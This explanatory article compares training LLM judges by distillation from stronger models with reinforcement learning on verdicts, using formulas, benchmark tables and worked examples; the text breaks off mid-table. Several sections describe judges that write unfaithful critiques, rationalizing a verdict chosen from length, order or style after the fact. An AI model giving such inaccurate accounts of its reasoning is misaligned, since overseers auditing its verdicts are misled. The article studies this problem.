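# Critique-writing AI judges: distillation from stronger models versus reinforcement learning on verdicts

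## What is a critique judge, and what are the two ways to train one?

A critique judge is a language model that evaluates the answers of other language models. It receives a question and one or two answers, writes a critique explaining its reasons, and then gives a verdict, which either names the better answer or assigns a score. Papers also call the critique a rationale, feedback or a reasoning trace. Like other language models, the judge writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far.

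*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is a sentence listing sharks, whales and dolphins as common ocean animals. The judge writes a critique that first faults A for lacking depth and credits B with more detail. The critique then notes that the user asked for two species and B names three, so it calls A the more suitable answer. The judge's verdict is the single letter A.

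Without Mahan and colleagues' training, the same language model chose B. Its critique covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Like the other critique, it mentions that B names more than two animals, but it counts this in B's favour. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how a judge chooses and weighs its criteria from how rigorously it applies them. A verdict depends on both. The criterion for an arithmetic question is obvious, so the verdict depends on how rigorously the judge applies it, but on an open-ended question the choice of criterion can settle the verdict before any careful checking begins.

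### What judges are for

One use of a judge is to test whether a new model writes better emails or gives better advice than the old one. Such requests have no answer key. Human raters can compare the answers, but they are slow and expensive, so developers use a judge instead.

The other use is supplying the reward when someone trains another model. In reinforcement learning a model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and the training makes high-reward outputs more probable. The model in training is called the policy. For years the usual source of the reward was a scalar reward model, a network that reads an answer and returns one number, $r$. Developers fit it to human comparisons by assuming that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

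$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The number comes with no explanation. A generative reward model is a judge in the same position: it writes text before its verdict, and its verdicts serve as the reward for the policy. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a prominent recent case. For tasks that no simple program can check, the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models from the later stages of training. The policy itself acts as the judge, and DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to its judging as well.

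Mistakes do more harm in this second use. A judge that scores long answers too highly will get a few comparisons wrong when ranking models, but if it supplies the reward, the policy will learn to write long answers.

A judge could do both jobs by printing only a letter. The first argument for a critique is accuracy. The model computes each token from all the text before it, so it can use the critique to list what matters, or to solve a mathematics problem itself, before it gives a verdict. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) credits the written critique with making judges more robust and better at generalizing than scalar models. The second argument is that people want to audit verdicts. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the judge Auto-J, argues that explanations make evaluation more reliable and help people take part in it. A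 critique can also guide revision. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a critic model for this purpose, to point out errors and suggest improvements.

Each purpose places different requirements on the critique. If only the verdict's accuracy matters, the critique can be any text that improves the verdict, even if no human could follow it. A critique used for revision must be true of the answer, whether or not it influenced the verdict. Auditing is more demanding because the auditor wants to know why the judge decided as it did. The critique must therefore be faithful, meaning that it states the considerations that actually produced the verdict. Suppose a critique attributes answer A's win to answer B ignoring the instruction, when A actually won because it appeared first. Even if B did ignore the instruction, the critique will mislead the auditor about how the judge will treat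 the next pair.

### Copying a teacher, or learning from verdicts

Any capable language model will act as a judge if asked. There are two main ways to train it to do this better.

The first way to train a critique judge is distillation. A stronger model, the teacher, writes critiques and verdicts for a large set of judging tasks, and developers train another model, the student, to reproduce them. This is called supervised fine-tuning because it adjusts a model that already works, using examples that include the exact text the student should produce. At each step, the student receives the question, the answers and the teacher's text so far, and computes probabilities for the next token. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more probable. This repeats for each token of the critique and then the verdict.

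Write $x$ for the question, $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the answers, $c$ for the teacher's critique and $v$ for the verdict at the end of it. The quantity that the training pushes down, in the form that Mahan and colleagues give it, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(c \mid x, y_A, y_B) \;-\; \log p(v \mid x, y_A, y_B, c).$$

The first term is large when the student assigns a low probability to the teacher's critique, and the second is large when it assigns a low probability to the verdict given that critique. In the ocean example, the critique is more than a hundred words long and the verdict is one letter, so nearly all of the student's training on this text would go toward predicting the critique.

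The second way is outcome reinforcement learning, and it needs no teacher. It needs a label, $v^*$, that records which answer is better; often the label comes from human raters. The judge writes a critique and a verdict of its own, and a simple program compares the verdict with the label. In the basic version the reward is

$$R = 1 \text{ if } v = v^*, \quad R = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The critique $c$ does not appear in this formula. It affects the reward only through the verdict that follows it.

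Most of these projects use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a judge makes eight attempts at the ocean question, and five end in A and three in B. The label is A, so the average reward is 5/8. The five correct attempts score above that, so training makes their tokens more probable and the tokens of the other three less probable. This applies to every token in an attempt, including those in the critique, even though nothing has checked the critique's content.

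Distillation trains the student to match every word of the teacher's critique, while outcome reinforcement learning rewards only the verdict. If the teacher wrote "B names three species" and the student would have written "B lists one animal too many", distillation would still pull the student toward the teacher's wording, even though both sentences have the right idea. Outcome reinforcement learning would reward either sentence equally, but it would also give the same reward to a bad reason for the same verdict. Of the five successful attempts, one might choose A because the user asked for two species, another because A is shorter, and a third because A came first, and all three would earn the same reward. Su and colleagues make the general point that critiques of different quality get the same reward whenever they reach the same verdict.

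Distillation came first. In 2023 the best judges were closed commercial models, above all OpenAI's GPT-4. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, objected to their cost, secrecy and version changes that users could not control, and trained an open model on feedback written by GPT-4. Li and colleagues trained Auto-J on GPT-4's judgments the same year. Shepherd was an exception, since Wang and colleagues took its critiques from online forums and human annotators. Dependence on GPT-4 was still so common a year later that *Self-Judge* (2024) presented its method as apparently the first to train a judge without GPT-4's scores. Reinforcement learning spread from 2025, with *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which listed not needing written reasoning as training data among the method's advantages, and *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Chen, Li and colleagues (2025),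 in *RM-R1*, used distillation first and then reinforcement learning. By autumn 2026, Hong and colleagues were calling outcome reinforcement learning the dominant way to train a judge, though many current judges still learn from both a stronger model's outputs and rewards for correct verdicts.

### What could go wrong with each

With distillation, a critique may give the teacher's reasons for a verdict rather than the student's own. When the teacher writes that B names three species, it has presumably compared B's list with the request. The student learns to write similar sentences in similar places. It may do this fluently, and even correctly, while basing its verdict on something else, such as a preference for short answers.

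The distillation loss doesn't require the student to base its verdict on the critique. Its second term trains the student to produce the verdict given both the critique and the two answers. The student could learn to derive the verdict from the critique, in which case the teacher's reasons would have become its own. But in the training data, the teacher's critique and the answers normally support the same verdict, so a student that ignores the critique can do as well as one that follows it.

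The corresponding worry about outcome reinforcement learning is that, because only the verdict earns a reward, the model may learn to write any critique that reaches the right verdict, even an unsound one. Judging is unusually prone to this because a random guess between two verdicts is right half the time. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics and programming, where there are so many possible solutions that a model rarely finds a correct one by luck. An unreliable critique of two answers can easily reach the correct verdict, and training then reinforces it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen in a single judgment. The judge picks a winner from surface features such as length or style, then writes its assessment of each criterion to support that choice, which the paper calls post-hoc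 rationalization.

The verdict reward can still improve critiques indirectly. If a critique helps the judge find the better answer, attempts that contain such critiques will succeed more often, and over many tasks the reward will favour them. Hong and colleagues accept that the verdict reward shapes the choice of criteria in this way, but they object that it gives little guidance, because every token receives the same credit whatever it contributed. The indirect effect is also limited by how much the verdict depends on the critique, because a judge that can pick the winner from the answers alone will be rewarded whatever it writes in between.

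Both arguments therefore depend on how much the critique contributes to the verdict, which is unknown. If it contributes a lot, a distilled student is using the reasons it copied, and rewarding correct verdicts also pushes the model to reason well. If it contributes little, both worries are serious. A distilled student may still write a sensible critique, but its verdict may not depend on it. Reinforcement learning on verdicts doesn't separately check whether the critique is sensible at all.

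A judge can reach the correct verdict without a sound critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two general-purpose OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, as the judges. A user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Both models choose answer B, as the human expert did, so a test of verdicts marks both correct. The critique from o3 says that A's advertisements break the limit and never name the product. The critique from o3-mini praises B for its emoji and for a heading that announces advertisements of under 100 characters, without checking whether they are.

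## How are judges trained on a stronger model's critiques?

A distilled judge's learning depends on how the teacher model produced the training critiques. If the teacher was given the correct verdict, it wrote a critique to justify that verdict. If it produced its own verdicts, some are wrong, and developers have to find and remove them. The order of critique and verdict also matters, because a judge cannot base its verdict on reasons it writes afterwards. The 2023 and 2024 judges differ on each of these points.

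### Prometheus: critiques that fit a chosen score

Prometheus scores a single answer from 1 to 5. It receives the user's instruction, the answer, a reference answer that deserves a 5, and a rubric that names a criterion and describes what earns each score. Kim and colleagues produced 100,000 training examples in this format, with GPT-4 writing nearly all of the text.

The researchers started by writing 50 rubrics. They showed GPT-4 four at a time and had it brainstorm new ones, then paraphrase the results so that the student model would be trained on similar criteria in different words. This brought the total to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to which the criterion applies, since whether a text is formal enough for one's boss, for example, is irrelevant to a mathematics problem. It also wrote a reference answer to each instruction.

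The last step produced the answers and the critiques together. For each of the 20,000 instructions, GPT-4 received a separate prompt for each score, with instructions to write an answer that would get that score and explain why. The answer had to have as many sentences as the reference answer, so that its length would not reveal the score, and the critique had to state the overall score in its last sentence.

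GPT-4 received the score first and wrote an answer and a critique to match, so it never had to judge an answer. Such a critique is label-conditioned, meaning that its writer knew the correct verdict beforehand. The method gives 20,000 examples per score, but it relies on GPT-4 being able to write an answer that deserves exactly the requested score, such as a 3.

A test by Kim and colleagues casts doubt on that assumption. They made a test set in the same way, with new rubrics, and had GPT-4 score the answers without seeing the target scores. Its scores had a correlation of 0.743 with the targets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The larger version of Prometheus reached 0.860. Kim and colleagues attribute Prometheus's higher correlation to its training on the same kind of data, which suggests that it partly learned how GPT-4 writes when asked for an answer that deserves a given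 score. Their procedure does not discard answers that missed their target scores.

The students were two versions of Meta's Llama-2-Chat, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Write $x$ for the instruction, $y$ for the answer, $e$ for the rubric, $a$ for the reference answer, $c_1, \dots, c_T$ for the tokens of the critique and $s$ for the score. The training pushes down

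$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(c_t \mid x, y, e, a, c_{<t}) \;-\; \log p(s \mid x, y, e, a, c_1, \dots, c_T),$$

where $c_{<t}$ stands for the critique's tokens before position $t$. This is the distillation loss from the previous section, with one answer instead of two and the critique's term split into tokens. The student gets no training on predicting the instruction or the rubric; Kim and colleagues found that including the instruction made the judge worse. The last term asks for very little. The critique's final sentence already states the score, so the student only has to copy a number it has just written. Its real decision happens in that sentence or before it.

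Kim and colleagues compared Prometheus's scores with human scores on 45 answers, each with its own rubric and none about mathematics or code. The correlation was 0.897, against 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo. The lead over GPT-4 means little with so few answers. On three benchmarks of answers from ordinary chatbots, Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4's scores was only about 0.47, while the correlation between GPT-4's own repeated scores was 0.835 or higher.

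In the same human study, annotators preferred Prometheus's critique to GPT-4's 58.62 percent of the time and to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 79.57 percent of the time. They rejected GPT-4's critiques mostly for being too general and Prometheus's mostly for being too harsh.

One of the published examples gives reason to doubt this apparently good result for distillation. In a riddle, a man faces a pole shortly after sunrise and its shadow falls to his right. The shadow points west, so he is facing south. A chatbot answered east. GPT-4's critique correctly gave the direction as south and scored the answer 3. Prometheus's critique wrongly gave it as west and scored the answer 1. The annotators marked GPT-4's critique down as too abstract and preferred Prometheus's, which was detailed and confident but wrong.

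Learning to write critiques improved Prometheus's scores. When Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version to output only the score, its correlation with the target scores on new rubrics fell from 0.847 to 0.673. On Vicuna Bench, a benchmark of ordinary chatbot answers, it fell much less, from 0.457 to 0.413. Most of the benefit was therefore on data made in the same way as the training set.

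### What Prometheus 2 changed

Prometheus could only score single answers. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons by reusing the old data. Each instruction already had five answers with scores from 1 to 5, which make ten possible pairs, so 20,000 instructions gave 200,000 comparisons. The answer with the higher target score counted as the better one, even if GPT-4 had missed the target when writing either answer. GPT-4 then wrote a new critique for each pair, describing what the two answers had in common and how they differed.

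The base models were newer, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B from the French company Mistral. Kim and colleagues trained one copy on scoring and another on comparing, then merged them. In the simplest form of merging, each parameter of the final judge is a weighted average of the two copies,

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{scoring}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{comparing}}.$$

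Prometheus 2 merged models trained separately on two tasks, and its paper reports that this worked better than training one model on both. On the FLASK benchmark, correlation with human scores rose from 0.449 for the larger Prometheus to 0.555 for the larger Prometheus 2. A GPT-4 version from late 2023 reached 0.679.

### Auto-J: GPT-4 decides, then human labels filter

For Auto-J, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers itself. Li and colleagues sorted user requests into 58 scenarios, such as planning a trip or correcting code, and wrote 332 criteria for them. They took the pairs from six public datasets in which people had already marked the better answer or a tie. GPT-4 saw the request, the two answers and the scenario's criteria, but not the human label. It listed the factors that distinguished the answers and then gave its decision. Li and colleagues discarded every judgment that disagreed with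 the human label and kept at most 100 per scenario, which left 3,436 pairs.

This filter removes wrong verdicts but not correct verdicts with bad reasons, because it doesn't check the reasons. It also removes cases where GPT-4 was right and the human was wrong.

Li and colleagues added 960 single answers without any such filter. GPT-4 critiqued each answer twice, once with the scenario's criteria and once without them, then merged the two critiques and rated the answer from 1 to 10.

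The student was the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. Li and colleagues left the criteria out of its input because early versions that received them mostly paraphrased them. The student had to learn the criteria from GPT-4's critiques. Li and colleagues also showed it each pair of answers in both orders to stop it from favouring whichever came first.

Li and colleagues tested Auto-J on 1,392 pairs of answers, and counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label whichever answer came first. Auto-J scored 55.0 percent, GPT-4 62.3 and ChatGPT 42.7. GPT-4 and human graders both preferred Auto-J's critiques of single answers to those of every other model, including GPT-4, though the human graders called many more ties than GPT-4 did. Li and colleagues suspect that the clear structure of Auto-J's critiques led GPT-4 to give less weight to their content when grading.

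One of the showcase examples for Auto-J has the weakness that the filter would miss. A user wants an email telling the family about Thanksgiving flights, and Auto-J picks the second of two drafts, as the human did. One reason it gives is that the second draft has more information, "such as the arrival and departure dates", but both drafts give both dates, and the second adds only the days of the week. Another reason is sound, since only the second draft asks about plans for meals and activities. The verdict is correct, but the text doesn't show which reasons mattered.

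Li and colleagues also trained a version of Auto-J that outputs only the verdict. It scored 55.0 percent too, so learning to write critiques neither helped nor hurt the verdicts. This differs from the result for Prometheus, perhaps because GPT-4 wrote each answer in Prometheus's training data together with its critique, which would make the critique unusually informative about the score. Auto-J's verdicts might still depend on its critiques when it writes them, but it evidently did not need critiques to reach this accuracy.

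### Shepherd: critiques that people wrote

Wang and colleagues trained Shepherd mostly on critiques from Stack Exchange and 16 question-and-answer communities on Reddit, so it isn't a case of distillation from a stronger model. They treated a post as the question, a top-level comment as the answer, and a reply to that comment as the critique. In one training example, the reply tells someone that they are "obviously wrong" about Internet Explorer, then pleads for somebody to kill the browser.

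To find useful replies, they searched for phrases of agreement and disagreement, and for cases where the author edited the answer after the reply. They then filtered the replies by votes. A reply that called an answer wrong needed a higher vote score than the answer. A reply that suggested improvements to a good answer needed some votes, and the answer needed at least ten. The votes are a noisy check on the critique itself, whereas Auto-J's filter checks only the verdict.

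The remaining 1,317 examples came from paid expert reviewers, who saw a correct answer next to the one they were criticising. GPT-4 also had a known answer to help it write Prometheus's critiques, but it had put the flaws into the criticised answers on purpose, while the reviewers had to find the errors themselves.

Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes critiques but gives no separate score. Its training used GPT-4 only to help choose among saved versions of the model. In human evaluation, Shepherd's critiques beat those of two similar-sized models and came close to ChatGPT's on average, although Wang and colleagues found ChatGPT better at judging whether an answer was right. So a small model can learn to write critiques that people like without a stronger model to copy. Because Shepherd gives no verdict, it can't be used to test whether critiques and verdicts stay consistent.

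### Judges that give the verdict first

JudgeLM and PandaLM give the verdict before the explanation. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2025) trained the JudgeLM judges, which have 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, on judgments from GPT-4. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data for PandaLM, an earlier 7-billion-parameter judge, as preferences from crowd workers, which would make PandaLM another impure case of distillation.

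Tan and colleagues stopped JudgeLM after 16 tokens when they tested it. That was enough to get its scores, which come before the explanation and so could not have been influenced by it. PandaLM is a slight exception because its software generates four candidate outputs at once and picks the most probable, so later text can affect which one it picks.

| Judge | Who supplied the training judgments | Did they know the correct verdict? | Order of the output | Filter for errors |
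|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | Yes, the prompt gave the score | Critique, then score | None |
| Prometheus 2 | GPT-4 | Existing scores fixed every verdict | Critique, then verdict | Quality check on the new comparisons |
| Auto-J | GPT-4 | No | Critique, then verdict | Human labels for pairs, none for single answers |
| Shepherd | Forum users and expert reviewers | Reviewers saw a correct answer | Critique only | Keywords and votes |
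| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | No, GPT-4's judgment was the label | Scores, then explanation | Unclear |
| PandaLM | Crowd workers, according to Tan and colleagues | No, they chose it | Verdict, then explanation | Unclear |

Among the judges that write a critique before the verdict, only Auto-J learned from a teacher that had to reach its own verdicts, so the critiques it learned from may give the teacher's real reasons. Prometheus learned from critiques that GPT-4 wrote to explain scores it was given.

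### How these judges fared on harder tests

In 2024 Tan and colleagues tested this generation of judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, answer difficult questions several times, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, and the correct and incorrect answers have nearly the same average length, so a judge can't do well by preferring a certain style. Each judge saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, giving 700 verdicts per judge. A pair counted as correct if the judge picked the right answer both times, or picked it once and called a tie the other time.

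| Judge | Pairs correct | Pairs where the verdict changed with the order | Ties, of 700 | Invalid verdicts, of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 13.1% | 29.1% | 479 | 62 |
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | 25.1% | 59.7% | 72 | 0 |
| JudgeLM, 33 billion | 35.7% | 38.0% | 92 | 0 |
| Prometheus 2, Mistral-7B | 34.9% | 52.3% | 0 | 73 |
| Prometheus 2, Mixtral-8x7B | 40.3% | 40.0% | 0 | 41 |
| Auto-J | 36.6% | 43.7% | 33 | 0 |

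A judge that flips a coin for every verdict would get only 25 percent of the pairs right, because it has to choose correctly in both orders. Tan and colleagues put random guessing at 50 percent and describe these judges as performing significantly below it, which is too harsh. Most of them beat 25 percent, and JudgeLM's smallest version matched it. Auto-J's figures imply that it chose the wrong answer in both orders on roughly 20 percent of pairs. When its verdict stayed the same after the swap, it was right about two times in three. It lost more pairs because its verdict changed with the order of the answers than because it was consistently wrong.

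Some of the failures have little to do with judgment. A third version of Prometheus 2, with extra training, gave no usable verdict in 246 of 700 attempts. Its invalid outputs included "10/10" and "Neither A nor B". PandaLM and JudgeLM can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of many answers.

The results don't show that fine-tuning makes a judge worse. An earlier release of the Mistral model behind Prometheus 2 did far worse without judge training. With one prompt it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts, and with another it declared a tie in 618. In 2024, the company Skywork built two judges on the newer Llama 3.1 models. They scored 53.4 and 57.4 percent, compared with 40.9 and 52.3 percent for the same models without judge training. GPT-4o got only 50.9 or 56.6 percent, depending on the prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini, a later model that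 reasons at length before answering, reached 80.9 percent without judge training. JudgeBench's low scores now mostly reflect what small models from 2023 and early 2024 could do.

A more lasting worry is that a fine-tuned judge behaves like a classifier for one task, good on data like its training set and unreliable elsewhere. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that such judges often struggle on unfamiliar tasks. For example, Kim and colleagues' first paper describes a judge trained on FLASK's own data, which has 12 broad criteria instead of 1,000 specific ones. It beat Prometheus on FLASK's test questions, with a correlation of 0.517 against 0.467. But on a separate test of human preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, it scored 67.4 percent, below the 73.8 percent scored by the model it was fine-tuned from.

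*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge goes out of date as the models it evaluates improve. Singh and colleagues split answer-writing models into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weaker models were right 17 to 26 percent of the time and the stronger ones 42 to 50 percent. They then trained three judges on answers from one group and tested them on answers from both. They used a filter like Auto-J's to keep only the teacher's critiques that ended in the correct verdict.

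With plain distillation, judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 4.1, 4.0 and 0.9 percentage points. The judges may have been out of date, or the stronger models' mistakes may just be harder to spot. Retraining on the stronger models' answers helps to separate these explanations. It recovered 0.3, 2.0 and 1.1 points, so nearly all of the first judge's loss seems to come from harder pairs.

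Retraining helped much more with direct preference optimization, by 4.3 to 7.0 points. This method trains the student to favour a teacher output with the correct verdict over one with the wrong verdict. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers also remained fairly accurate on the weaker models' answers, so updating a judge sacrifices little accuracy on those answers.

Singh and colleagues also tested judges on fresh answers to training questions and to questions the judges had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in nearly every case. The loss was at most 4.7 points with plain distillation, but reached 10.2 points for the largest judge when they combined distillation with preference optimization. A judge that had only learned how to examine an answer should do equally well on both sets. The gap suggests that these judges also learned something about the training questions,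 possibly the solutions.

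## How does reinforcement learning train a judge from verdicts alone?

The distilled judges learned by imitating a stronger model's text. In outcome reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own critiques, and training makes each critique more likely if the verdict that follows it is correct and less likely if it is wrong.

### One training step

Take the ocean question again, where five of the judge's eight judgments end in the correct verdict, A, and earn a reward of 1, while the other three earn 0. GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how much better that judgment did than the rest of its group:

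$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \eta}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $\eta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375}$, or about 0.484. A correct judgment therefore has an advantage of 0.375/0.484, about +0.77, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.625/0.484, about −1.29.

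GRPO applies a judgment's advantage to every token in it. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote it. For each token, training pushes up

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Training makes a token more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The clipping limits how much one batch of judgments can change that probability. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, for example, making a token from a correct judgment more than 20 percent more probable doesn't increase the objective any further. The last term is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the judge $\pi_\theta$ moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the judge before training.

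Every token of a correct judgment therefore gets +0.77, even if the judge chose A only because it came first. Suppose that in one of the three wrong judgments, the judge noticed that B names three species instead of two, but counted the extra one in B's favour. Every token of that judgment gets −1.29, including the accurate observation.

The size of the push depends on the share $p$ of judgments in the group that are correct. Each correct judgment gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. When only one judgment in eight is correct, its tokens get +2.65, more than three times as much as in the ocean example. That judgment may contain the only good critique in the group, or it may be a lucky guess.

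If all eight judgments are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The verdicts then provide no signal about the critiques, even if some are sound and others absurd. So as a judge improves, it learns nothing more about writing critiques from a growing share of its training pairs.

### Why the reward leaves the critique open

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, state the problem formally. Write $z$ for the question and the two answers together, $c$ for a critique, $v$ for a verdict and $v^*$ for the correct one. The judge writes critique $c$ with probability $\pi(c \mid z)$ and then gives the correct verdict with probability $\pi(v^* \mid z, c)$. Its expected reward is the sum over all the critiques it might write:

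$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_c \pi(c \mid z)\,\pi(v^* \mid z, c) = \pi(v^* \mid z).$$

The critique drops out of the sum, leaving only the overall probability of the correct verdict. For example, one judge might always check how many species each answer names, while another always discusses tone. If both pick A, the correct verdict, 80 percent of the time, both have an expected reward of 0.8, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

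The penalty for moving away from the reference model applies to the critique, so between two equally accurate judges, the full objective favours the one that writes more like the reference model. This can preserve both good and bad critique habits that the model had before training.

### When a verdict reward can still improve the critique

Training can still favour good critiques indirectly, as long as they lead to the correct verdict more often than the judge's other critiques. Write $a(c)$ for the probability of the correct verdict after critique $c$, and $\bar{a}$ for the average of $a(c)$ over everything the judge writes. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average push on critique $c$ is about

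$$a(c) - \bar{a}.$$

Suppose half of the judge's critiques of the ocean answers count the species, and 90 percent of those reach the correct verdict. The other half praise detail, and 60 percent of those reach the correct verdict. The overall average is 75 percent, so counting species gets an average push of +0.15 and praising detail gets −0.15. Some individual judgments will still receive undeserved credit or blame, but over many samples the judge will learn to count the species.

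*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which trains judges this way, also argues that a simple reward for correct verdicts can teach a model the patterns of reasoning that lead to them. Training no longer favors one kind of critique over the other if the judge picks the winner from the answers alone, because both kinds then end in the correct verdict 75 percent of the time.

The argument is strongest for hard mathematics problems, where a judge that solves the problem in its critique can see which answer is right, while one that comments on the layout is mostly guessing. It is weakest for pairs that the judge can settle at a glance. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues train judges with a variant of GRPO and describe language-model judges as good at simple domains such as chat quality but poor at ones that demand reasoning. The verdict reward should therefore improve critiques most in the domains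 where judges most need help.

The reward selects for reasons that predict the label, which may not be good reasons. If the human raters who produced the labels tended to prefer longer emails, a critique that praises length will often lead to the "correct" verdict, and training will reinforce it. Training can also reinforce irrelevant text. If a critique solves an equation and then adds an invented complaint about rudeness, every token of the complaint gets the same advantage as the solution.

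### JudgeLRM

Chen and colleagues trained JudgeLRM from two of Alibaba's general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used only reinforcement learning, with no distillation stage, on the 100,000 training examples from JudgeLM. GPT-4 supplied the scores in that dataset, so JudgeLRM still learns from a stronger model's verdicts, though not from its critiques.

The judge writes its reasoning between a pair of tags and then scores each answer from 1 to 10. Its reward is the sum of four parts:

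| Part | What it checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Tags and score range | 1.0 if the tags are correct, −0.5 for scores outside the range, −1.0 for severe errors |
| Relation | Whether the scores favour the same answer as GPT-4's, or tie where GPT-4's do | 2.0 if so, −1.5 if not |
| Absolute | Distance from GPT-4's two scores | 1.0 for an exact match, 0.6 if the relation is right and the errors add up to at most 2, otherwise 0 |
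| Confidence | Gap between the two scores | 0.2 if the relation is right and the gap is at least as large as GPT-4's, otherwise 0 |

If GPT-4 scored the two answers 8 and 5, a judge that gives the same scores earns the maximum reward of 4.2. Scores of 9 and 4 earn 3.8, and scores of 7 and 6 earn 3.6 because the gap is too small. Scores of 5 and 8 favour the wrong answer and earn −0.5. The confidence part of the reward does not penalise too large a gap, so it favours overstating the gap over understating it.

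The format part of the reward checks that the reasoning has its tags, and the other three parts compare numbers. A judge could therefore write anything between the tags without changing its reward, as long as its scores stayed the same. Nothing in the formulas supports Chen and colleagues' claim that this design promotes faithful reasoning.

Chen and colleagues mainly compared their judges with the same Qwen models after supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. They tested both on new JudgeLM questions, labeled by GPT-4, and on PandaLM's test set, labeled by humans. They report F1 scores, which combine how often a judge's verdicts of each kind are right with what share of the cases of that kind it finds.

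| Test set | Size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | JudgeLRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 3 billion | 51.57 | 66.10 | 72.12 |
| PandaLM | 7 billion | 59.81 | 67.98 | 75.05 |
| JudgeLM | 3 billion | 71.23 | 75.05 | 84.61 |
| JudgeLM | 7 billion | 78.28 | 83.06 | 84.73 |

Reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning by 6 to 7 points on PandaLM, but by only 1.67 points on JudgeLM for the 7-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning may be nearly as good at predicting GPT-4's verdicts but generalize less well to human verdicts.

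The large F1 gap between the smaller models on JudgeLM is probably misleading. The two models agree with GPT-4 almost equally often, 83.58 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 83.72 percent for JudgeLRM. Their F1 scores also seem to come from different formulas. F1 can be calculated from the overall precision and recall for the other Qwen-based models on this test, but not for the smaller supervised model.

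Chen and colleagues also trained JudgeLRM without the absolute and confidence parts of the reward, leaving only rewards for the correct format and the correct relation. The larger model's F1 on PandaLM fell from 75.05 to 70.36, which is 2.38 points above supervised fine-tuning. Most of its lead therefore depended on rewards for matching the size of GPT-4's scores, which contain more information than a verdict.

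A crude reward for critiques longer than 120 tokens did not improve the judge. F1 fell to 71.34, and agreement with the human labels stayed the same.

In reported results, JudgeLRM is only slightly more consistent than JudgeLM when the order of the answers is swapped. Chen and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict 84.50 percent of the time, and Zhu and colleagues report 83.57 percent for their finished JudgeLM of the same size. The JudgeLM figure in Chen and colleagues' comparison is lower, at 73.45 percent, but it comes from a test version trained on 3,500 examples.

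### Do the gains grow with the need for reasoning?

Chen and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning helps most where judging requires reasoning. They sorted 702 PandaLM questions into five domains by the app that inspired each one, and used a prompt to rate from 1 to 10 how much reasoning each judgment required. Ratings of 5 or more counted as needing reasoning. The gains below are in F1 for the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM.

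| Domain | Questions | Needing reasoning | Gain over supervised fine-tuning | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and media | 195 | 28.72% | 4.49 | 10.06 |
| Life utility | 190 | 24.21% | 4.26 | 7.86 |
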